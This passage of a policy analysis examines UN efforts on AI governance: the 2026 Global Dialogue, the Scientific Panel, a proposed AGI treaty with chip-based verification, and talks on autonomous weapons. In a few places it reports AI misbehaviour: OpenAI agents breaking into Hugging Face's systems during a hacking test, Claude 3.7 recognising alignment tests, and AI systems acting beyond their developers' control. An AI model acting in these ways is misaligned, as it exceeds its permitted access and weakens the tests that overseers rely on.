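The panel's findings shaped the discussion. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants acknowledged the growing gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks. Afterwards, some of the experts Tanner and colleagues convened welcomed the panel's report for moving the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building and into safety. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract.

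### What the co-chairs wrote down

The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, recorded four areas of emerging convergence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives them as follows:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and narrowing them will take investment and cooperation.
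- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four points is about frontier safety, loss of control or competition between developers. They omit the European Union's warning about a race to the bottom and the panel's finding that nobody can yet reliably control highly autonomous agents. The first point mentions risks, which could include both, but in terms so broad that any government could accept them.

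A co-chairs' summary has little formal weight and commits no one. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs draft it, and governments neither negotiate nor vote on it. The co-chairs could therefore have recorded disagreement over frontier safety without anybody's approval. They listed areas of convergence instead, which left rivals with little indication of where the others stood on the risks most relevant to a race.

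### Can shared science slow a race?

In the two-player example, the incentive to race alone disappears only when the players put the chance of disaster above 25 per cent. To remove that incentive, a scientific report would have to convince both players that the chance is that high. At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, racing against a careful rival is still worth 3.6, compared with 3 for being careful, and both players will race.

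The panel's findings do not settle which side of that line the real contest is on. Bengio says that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. An official who puts the chance at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both agree with him. The panel may be right to give no probability if the evidence does not support one, but without one, governments can accept every finding and keep their existing estimates of the risk.

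The same report could also make winning look more attractive. It describes fast-growing capabilities, potential benefits that are "enormous", and frontier models that help their owners build the next generation. Suppose these findings persuade a government that a successful race is worth 6 instead of 4. Caution is then the better choice only if the chance of disaster exceeds 50 per cent. A government that raises its estimates of both the danger and the value of winning may therefore have as much incentive to race as before.

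A government convinced of the danger still has to consider what its rival thinks. If Beijing accepts the panel's findings but sees only an even chance that Washington will hold back, it will race, because holding back in the example requires at least a two-thirds chance. Presenting the report to both governments in one room helps, because each then knows that the other has heard it. The American vote against the panel makes trust harder. Officials in Washington may well take the science seriously, but Beijing cannot infer that from their public position.

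Some evidence suggests that international science can influence policy in China. At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants noted that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international safety reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. Sharing categories helps two countries discuss the same problem, but it is not evidence that either has slowed its AI development.

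An accident can prompt a developer to act sooner than a report can. The panel warned that existing ways of testing and overseeing agents were inadequate. Less than two weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It did so in response to the break-in rather than the panel's warning.

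Shared science may still matter after such an event. Without it, each government could dismiss the accident as one company's carelessness. A panel that both sides trusted could tell them whether the same failure was likely elsewhere. Under its current rules, the panel could do so in a thematic brief without waiting for the next annual report, but it could not force the company to hand over its records.

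### How independent is the panel?

Rivals will revise their beliefs only if they trust the source. Within days of the report, Tech Policy Press published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* (2026), in which five academics, including Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum, disputed the panel's claim to be independent.

The rules offer some protection. Members serve in a personal capacity, declare their interests and cannot form large national or corporate blocs. The panel says it had full discretion over its report's contents. But as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre notes, members come from the private sector and government as well as from academia and civil society. The Assembly requires donors' contributions to be made public, but not members' declarations of interest. The list of members at the front of the report gives their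 countries but not their employers. Publishing the declarations would be a simple way to answer part of the criticism.

Industry experience has advantages too, since people who have built frontier systems understand how they fail. The panel's deeper dependence on industry is for information, and removing every member with industry links would not change that. Its account of Mythos relied heavily on what Anthropic and its partners had published, because outsiders had few other sources.

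The panel's conclusions on control also overlap with those of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Bengio and which the panel cites repeatedly. Some of the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues saw the two reports as a sign of convergence on AI's risks. The links between the reports are a reason to give their agreement less weight than that of two independent reports. However, many of the UN panel's members came from countries with no great stake in either document, and they were free to disagree.

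In Geneva, the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise its evidence. Bengio has called elsewhere for licensing. Keeping policy advice out of the panel's work makes it easier for a government that opposes licensing to accept the panel's findings, but it leaves other bodies to turn them into a proposal.

### The brakes and the passengers

The panel's figures support Nighat Dad's view that a few AI companies and their host governments control "the brakes". Two countries have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, and private companies make nearly all the notable models. A slowdown would require those governments and companies to agree, and the approval of the other 191 UN members would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

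Defenders of the Dialogue instead see its purpose as giving people everywhere a voice. In Guterres's view, the panel lets every country take part on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity. According to IT-Online, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped that Geneva would be "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. People everywhere will bear the consequences if a frontier system causes a disaster, so they have a claim to be heard even if their governments cannot prevent it.

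A universal forum may also indirectly influence the race somewhat, because most of the world's potential customers live outside the United States and China. Their governments could refuse to buy models that had not passed a common safety test, and the panel's evidence could help them write the test. But they would need technical staff that most of them lack, and they would have to turn down useful products while their neighbours bought them. The developing countries' request for capacity can therefore be read as partly a request for the means to bargain with developers.

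### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October 2026. They have a stronger mandate than their predecessors. As well as writing a summary, they must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

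At that review, governments may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's current members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has fixed dates for only the first two Dialogues. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover only one more meeting. The panel could therefore outlast the forum where it presents its reports.

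The common understandings would not bind states either, but they would be more informative than the Geneva summary because governments would have agreed to them. If the United States and China both accepted a line saying that frontier models need testing before release, each would learn something about the other. But because governments must agree on the text, those that prefer to leave out frontier safety would have a chance to do so, and most governments had other priorities in the Geneva consultations.

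## The former Assembly presidents' report on AGI

*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (May 2025) is a short report on AGI and the race between developers. Nine experts wrote it for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents. A year later, the UN's Scientific Panel gave each subject one sentence. The experts proposed a treaty on AGI and a study of a UN agency to go with it. Such a treaty would work only if states could check each other's promises to hold back, a problem the experts raised but did not solve.

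### Who wrote it, and for whom

The Council consists of the current president of the Assembly and all living former ones, according to The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025). It supports the current president and has no authority over member states. In April 2025 it still hoped to become a permanent observer at the Assembly, a hope it repeated in a declaration from its meeting in Bratislava. Galbavy (2025) sent the declaration to the UN on Slovakia's behalf in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. In its one paragraph on AGI, the former presidents welcomed an interim version of the report, asked the experts to finish it, and wanted it sent to the Assembly's president. They did not endorse any particular recommendation.

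Some of the press mistook the report for UN policy. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented it as a warning from the United Nations, although no UN body had adopted the report.

Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, chaired the panel. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel; Stuart Russell, who was a co-chair of the OECD's expert group; Jaan Tallinn, who had served on the UN advisory body; and Xue Lan, who chaired China's national committee of experts on AI governance. The others were Joon Ho Kwak, an adviser to South Korea's AI safety institute; Renan Araujo, a Brazilian policy researcher; Mariana Todorova, a former Bulgarian member of parliament; and José Jaime Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute. Xue's membership suggests that someone close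 to Chinese policymaking could accept the report's wording, but the panel had no well-known sceptic about AGI.

The panel's terms of reference, reproduced in an annex to the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, also decided part of its conclusions in advance. They required the experts to stress the urgency of AGI and help mobilise the Assembly, and already described a special session as probably the quickest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. In September 2024, before the panel first met, 230 people signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which asked for a special session and a convention that could lead to a UN agency. The panel therefore did more to develop an existing campaign's demands than to examine afresh what might work.

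### What counts as AGI, and when it might arrive

The body of the report uses "AGI" in its usual sense of AI that at least matches people at most cognitive tasks. The terms of reference use a stricter definition, which also requires AGI to be able to learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on many unfamiliar problems.

A year later, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council, divided this ambiguous idea of AGI into three stages. Early AGI matches or surpasses people at diverse cognitive tasks, and some say it already exists. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly, which Glenn thought possible in two to five years. Later AGI becomes superintelligence beyond human control. Treaty rules that began with early AGI might apply to products already on sale. Glenn warned that without regulation nobody might be able to turn off a mid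 AGI system, so rules that began at that stage might come too late.

All nine members believed that AGI "might well be developed within this decade". Slides from The Millennium Project (2025) changed this to within five years and gave reasons, including investment about ten times that of the Manhattan Project and the use of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it. These are reasons to expect rapid progress, but heavy spending is better evidence of what companies want than of what they will achieve. "Might well" also gives no probability that a government could use to decide how much to sacrifice in preparation.

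### Six dangers and a blunt account of the race

The experts listed six outcomes that governments should act to prevent:

- a loss of human control that nobody can reverse;
- help for states or terrorists in building weapons of mass destruction, and swarms of autonomous weapons that could count as a new kind;
- cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems;
- extreme concentration of wealth and power, with conflicts over AGI that could escalate into war;
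- threats to human existence, from misuse or from systems that seek power for themselves;
- the loss of AGI's benefits, such as cures for disease and an end to poverty, if people manage it badly.

Like the Scientific Panel's account of AI's benefits, the last item could make winning the race look more attractive.

The experts were much more direct about racing than the UN advisory body or the Scientific Panel. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog post by the futurist David Wood, reproduces the English text of their report. They wrote that nations and corporations "are prioritizing speed over security" and putting economic or military advantage ahead of safety protocols. They treated the commercial race and the arms race as one problem with one cause, the lack of binding international rules.

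Their evidence for this was thin. Their only source for the sentence on the rush to build AGI was OpenAI's response to a US government consultation on AI policy. A company's lobbying can show that it feels pressure from rivals, but not that it has cut any tests short. The experts also claimed that competition forces companies to put all their effort into capabilities instead of safety. That is too strong, since leading developers employ safety researchers, and Anthropic later restricted access to its Mythos model.

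### The five recommendations

The experts wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI, where governments would consider the other four proposals. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session if the Security Council or a majority of member states requests one. Ninety-seven governments would therefore be enough, and no permanent member could veto the request. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so it could make the request without the United States or its allies.

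A special session can have lasting effects even if it does not stop a race. At its 1978 session on disarmament, the Assembly set up the negotiating forum that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention 14 years later. After the session, the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

The second proposal was a Global AGI Observatory to track research and give governments early warnings. It would draw on the Scientific Panel, but the panel reviews published studies once a year, while the observatory would have to watch for dangerous advances. To do this it would need information that companies keep secret, and the experts did not explain how it would get this information. Its warnings could also backfire. A government that learns a rival is six months from AGI might negotiate, but it might instead speed up its own programme.

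The third was an international system of best practices and certification. The published report hardly describes it, because the paragraph under that heading repeats a general one about robust governance from an earlier section. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) later described a system that would certify the security, development and use of AGI and verify that it was aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive.

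Certifiers could check a developer's security today, but nobody knows how to certify that a highly capable system is not deceptive. The experts themselves wrote that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. They also cited Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, often recognised when it was being tested for alignment. A certificate based on such tests could therefore falsely reassure rivals.

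The fourth recommendation was a UN Framework Convention on AGI. It would sort AI into risk tiers and match each tier with international action, from technical standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskier systems. It would also set red lines or tripwires for AI development. A tripwire is a capability that triggers extra precautions when a system acquires it. These rules would limit what developers build, whereas the OECD's red lines apply to how people use AI.

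The experts took the idea of a convention from *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which describes the institutions in more detail. These could include a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The paper suggests that a core group of countries could start the convention, but that its rules should eventually apply to everyone.

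Finally, the experts asked for a fast study of whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible. This went further than the UN advisory body had in 2024, when it declined to recommend an agency. The experts mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model but warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

### Whether a convention and an agency could restrain a race

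A framework convention usually sets general duties and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer, but binding cuts in the chemicals that damage it came only with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. An AGI convention with no protocol would leave developers with the same incentives as before.

A protocol could limit development, and an agency could check that everyone observed the limit. The experts wanted the framework to be enforceable, but they did not say what would happen to a state that broke the limit. In the two-player game where each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even perfect inspection would not deter racing without a penalty.

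The Security Council is unlikely to impose penalties, because the United States and China can veto them. Parties to the Montreal Protocol used another method, restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Parties to an AI protocol could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. This would put pressure on most countries, but little on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and the pressure on China would fall as it makes more of its own.

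Inspections can work without penalties if each side would rather be careful as long as the other is. In the earlier example of this trust dilemma, a developer will be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be too. Suppose its confidence starts at one half, and inspectors catch a racing rival with probability d and never accuse a careful one. A clean inspection then raises its confidence to 1/(2 − d), which is more than two thirds when d is above one half. So even inspectors who miss four violations in ten could make restraint possible.

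### How inspectors could verify a limit on AI development

A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be the easiest rule to verify, because inspectors can look for the chips, buildings and electricity that computing requires. UN News (2026) reported that most of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers is in the United States and China, so inspections could begin in those two countries.

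Each state would first declare its large computing sites, perhaps all those above a certain number of chips or megawatts. Inspectors could compare the list with satellite images, building permits and electricity use. Existing methods are enough to find the largest AI data centres, because their substations and cooling equipment are hard to disguise. Finding sites becomes harder as the threshold falls, since a small AI site looks like any other data centre. States would also want to exempt military and intelligence sites, where forbidden training could then take place.

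Next, inspectors would count the chips. They could collect sales records from the few companies that design and make advanced chips, compare them with what each site declared, and check serial numbers on a sample of machines. Inspectors could realistically count new chips from the factory onwards if the manufacturers cooperate. Tracing chips already sold is harder, because some have changed hands or been smuggled abroad. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, whose output does not pass through the same suppliers.

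Inspectors who know where chips are still cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, because the same processors can do both. To solve this, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally store a record of the model they are working on. The developer would give inspectors an account of its training runs, and the inspectors would check that this account explained the records on a random sample of chips.

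Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a fraction f of the chips at a site has been used for forbidden work, checking n chips at random finds at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When that fraction is 1 per cent, a sample of 300 detects the violation about 95 per cent of the time, whether the site has 50,000 chips or 500,000. This assumes that each check is reliable, which is hard to ensure. A developer that controls its own machines might alter the records, but giving inspectors full access might expose trade secrets or military work.

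Mauricio Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this problem. Their 2025 paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. These include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, others could still expose a violation. But some of the necessary technology does not exist yet, and some of the rest has not been tested against a determined cheat.

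Finally, inspectors would have to look for undeclared computers. If a country has a million advanced chips and the records are accurate to within 2 per cent, up to 20,000 chips could be unaccounted for. Including cooling and networking, these might draw around 30 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training, together they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount poses systemic risk.

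The same hidden cluster would need about two years for a training run 50 times larger. So a hidden cluster of this size could break a strict limit quickly, but it could not keep pace with openly built frontier systems. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips and still enforce a ban on ever larger training runs, but not a ban on training anything as capable as an older model.

Ben Harack and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. However, governments would have to invest heavily in building and installing the equipment, and the main uncertainty is whether they would start early enough.

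Even if an agency could measure computing power perfectly, limiting it would not reliably limit what models can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. They can also make a finished model more capable by training it further or letting it work longer on each problem. An agency would have to revise its limits regularly and test the models directly, and it would again face the problem that a model may recognise a test.

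### Three objections to an AGI treaty

A treaty can avoid the term "AGI", since critics can fairly ask how states could regulate something they cannot define. The experts used two definitions, and by March 2026 supporters of their report were claiming that early AGI had already arrived. The treaty's rules could instead apply to measurable things such as training computation, or to particular abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers. The experts' risk tiers and tripwires would allow this. Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger, but a government can tell whether it has exceeded a limit on it, and a rival government can check whether it has complied.

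A harder objection is that rivals will not admit inspectors. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his September 2026 speech to the General Assembly. American officials are unlikely to open the country's data centres to a UN agency while that is the policy. *The UN's New AI Panel* (Fair Observer, 2026), an opinion piece that supports the AGI panel, also lists critics' fears that global oversight would make countries with strong technology industries less competitive.

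Glenn replies in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. The Soviet Union did accept intrusive American inspections under a 1987 missile treaty, after resisting them for decades. But by then both powers had large arsenals and could survive some cheating. A government that believes the first AGI will give its owner a decisive advantage may see even one undetected violation as too great a risk.

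An agency has some support within the industry. OpenAI proposed a global body that would include the United States and China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Glenn's slides for the Council also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting that the world may need something like the IAEA. A leading developer may sincerely want rules that bind both itself and its competitors, but it could also benefit if those rules kept newcomers out.

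The last objection is that treaties take longer to agree than AGI will take to develop. The experts conceded that national and international governance systems would take years to establish, while many forms of AGI could emerge before 2030. Even the UN's Scientific Panel, which does not have to train inspectors or inspect data centres, did not produce its first report until 21 months after the Global Digital Compact.

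Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose saving time by starting with a core group and improving the rules in stages. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, made a similar argument about protecting children from AI. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 she told governments they need not wait for all 193 member states to agree. This works well for child safety, because each country can protect its own children. A limit on frontier AI requires the countries that build it to take part, and a core group without the United States or China would not restrain either of them. Such a group could still develop and test inspection equipment, so the two countries would not have to start from nothing if they changed their minds.

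### The campaign for a special session

When the Millennium Project announced the report in May 2025, it expected official UN briefings within months, according to its *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Glenn spoke to the Council of Presidents that September and attended a dinner with Baerbock. But in March 2026 campaigners were still asking her office to send the report to member states and brief them on it.

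They made that request in the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which also went to the Secretary-General, his technology envoy and the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. The Club of Rome is a network best known for its 1972 study of the limits to economic growth. The signatories wanted a special session on AGI and an AGI working group within the Scientific Panel. They argued that the panel would take a year to produce its first results, by which time AI would have advanced by several generations.

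The letter had more than 30 signatories, but most came from futures research, economics and sustainability, and few were AI specialists. Glenn also signed it, so it was not an independent endorsement of his panel's work. The letter described $650 billion of expected spending by technology companies as investment in AGI, although much of that money pays for data centres that run existing products. The signatories were too pessimistic about the pace of the UN, as the Scientific Panel published its preliminary report less than four months later.

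Glenn reviewed the campaign in his May 2026 slides for the Council. The slides include remarks he attributes to Bengio, who regretted that the Scientific Panel had no AGI working group, though one group covered misalignment and related safety problems. The panel's members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. According to Glenn, Bengio met resistance from ordinary academics as well as members with industry links, and expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

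That expectation proved wrong. The July report discussed loss of control at length, and in September the panel published a brief on the subject that used the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. According to Borenstein, the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The campaigners therefore got much of the scientific attention they wanted without a working group on AGI, but governments did not take up their political proposals.

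Glenn's slides also show that, a year after the report, a request from member states for the special session was still only an item for discussion. Other items were further open letters, a draft treaty that Villalobos was leading at the Future of Life Institute, and a resolution to let willing states carry out the feasibility study for an agency. Another idea was for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, to help write model laws for licensing AGI. National licensing would not need the Assembly's approval, but it would restrain the race only if the main developers' own governments adopted it.

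Member states brought other AI proposals to the Assembly. On 31 August 2026 it adopted a resolution from Tajikistan that created an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*. At the general debate three weeks later, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, criticised technology companies for promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit AI models independently, but also said France intended to take part in the race to build them. By early December 2026, no member state appeared to have formally requested a special session on AGI.

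## Autonomous weapons and military AI at the UN

Armies already compete over drones and other weapons that use AI, and would do so even if nobody ever built AGI. Diplomats at the UN have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014. Most of these talks take place in Geneva among the parties to a 1980 weapons convention, who decide by consensus. The General Assembly has also passed nonbinding resolutions on the subject since 2023, by large majorities. In the first, it expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on international stability, "including the risk of an emerging arms race". The UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to study military AI, but the diplomats in these talks can address an arms race directly.

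### Consensus among 128 states

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or restricts weapons that governments consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. A group of governmental experts has led their work on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the usual description of these weapons: once activated, they can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

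In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate, which ran until 2026. The experts could draft the contents of an agreement but could not decide whether it would be legally binding. Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore take part without conceding that there should be one.

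Decisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one, including the leading developers of autonomous weapons. This rule keeps the military powers in the negotiations, since the other states cannot outvote them. It also lets a state that expects to win an arms race block rules meant to prevent one.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, turned states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as they debated. Much of the debate was about which weapons the text should cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a wider description might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, so adding "identify" could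 exclude weapons that ought to be covered. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, lists all three functions.

States also argued about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, but most states wanted to drop it because an autonomous weapon can injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. Bruun and colleagues think these technical disputes reflect states' interest in keeping particular weapons outside any future rules.

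The hardest question was how much control a person must have over a weapon. In 2025 most states supported the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which lets the required control vary with the circumstances. A missile defence system at sea, for example, may need less supervision than an armed drone over a town. But states disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria and Pakistan believed that existing law already implies a duty of human control, while the United States regarded control as useful guidance on how to obey the law, not as a legal requirement.

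### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Many governments favour a two-tier approach. They would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and regulate all others. This law, which governs armed conflict, requires fighters, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain.

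A ban in these terms would add little, since using such a weapon is already illegal. To restrain anyone before a weapon is used, it would also have to cover development and possession. The limits on lawful weapons could matter more, for example if they restricted where a weapon may operate, for how long, or what it may attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a stricter ban. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not objects such as bridges, which become military targets only in some circumstances. The distinction between people and objects has a practical basis, because software can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell whether a soldier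 is surrendering. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

### Existing law or a new treaty

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia argued for relying on existing law. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions. He accepted that humans must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Some states that sent Guterres their views on military AI similarly expected it to be more precise than people and to make fewer errors.

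If autonomous weapons would hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, a total ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This possibility is a serious argument against a total ban, but not against the two-tier approach, which would still allow weapons that people can use lawfully. The claim that machines make fewer errors also needs evidence from real battles, where an enemy tries to deceive the machine.

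Türkiye took a similar position to Russia's. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that references to control and judgment in the experts' final text created no new legal standards, and that the experts' work should not become the basis of a treaty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, even though the two countries' weapons are meant partly to deter each other.

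Austria replied that separate national interpretations could undermine international law. The dispute over human control supports this, because states cannot all safely rely on existing law if they disagree about whether it requires a person to be in control. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check that any new weapon would be lawful, but each state conducts its own review, and the United States has never ratified the protocol.

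Supporters of a treaty also worry about accountability. If a machine chooses the wrong target, a prosecutor may struggle to show that the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer intended the result. A treaty could make a particular person responsible for each use. Existing law could be interpreted the same way, but governments would have to agree on that interpretation, and they have not done so in more than a decade of talks.

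### The weaker text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It describes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. This was the first time the group had agreed on the possible contents of an instrument, and In den Bosch called the result monumental.

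To reach this agreement, the experts gave up several widely supported provisions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The experts removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the legal scope from international law in general to humanitarian law.

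Many of these changes came late. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the session ended. Belgium had already warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

The deletions matter because an arms race takes place during design and development. A rule on development could apply while a rival still has time to respond without building the same weapon, whereas a rule on use applies once a state has the weapon and wants to fire it. The experts did keep a requirement that users be able to understand a weapon's effects, according to in den Bosch, so designers still have some reason to avoid systems that nobody can explain.

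After the session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. This majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

### Two more years of talks

At a review conference in November, the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. The parties rejected this and instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

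Accounts differ on whether this counts as a negotiation. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) described formal negotiations without a guarantee of a binding result. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that countries had failed to agree on launching formal negotiations. The word "elaborate" allows either reading. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Its previous mandate covered only "elements". This is some progress, but governments could finish a text by 2028 and still disagree about whether it binds them.

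In *A New Agenda for Peace*, his July 2023 policy brief, Guterres recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The Los Angeles Times report describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, recalled after the conference that he had wanted a treaty concluded by then. States neither started negotiations nor concluded a treaty, so they missed the target on either reading.

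The main reason was opposition from military powers, each of which had a veto in the forum. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC Color and Khaama Press also named the United States and Israel as opponents. Binding rules had wide support, with about 100 countries wanting them within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press.

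The talks also delayed action elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues observed that during the group's three-year mandate, states were cautious in other forums because they were waiting to see what the group would produce. The new mandate could have the same effect until 2028. In den Bosch warned in March that states might wait until it was too late and technology had overtaken them (bdnews24, 2026).

Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president raised the issue in a Security Council debate at which Guterres also spoke. Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president* that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. The ICRC had also urged setting rules quickly, citing AI systems that acted beyond the control of the people who developed, tested or used them.

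### The votes in the General Assembly

Other states can outvote the military powers in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on these subjects do not bind them. Austria led the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea led those on AI in the military domain.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
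| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

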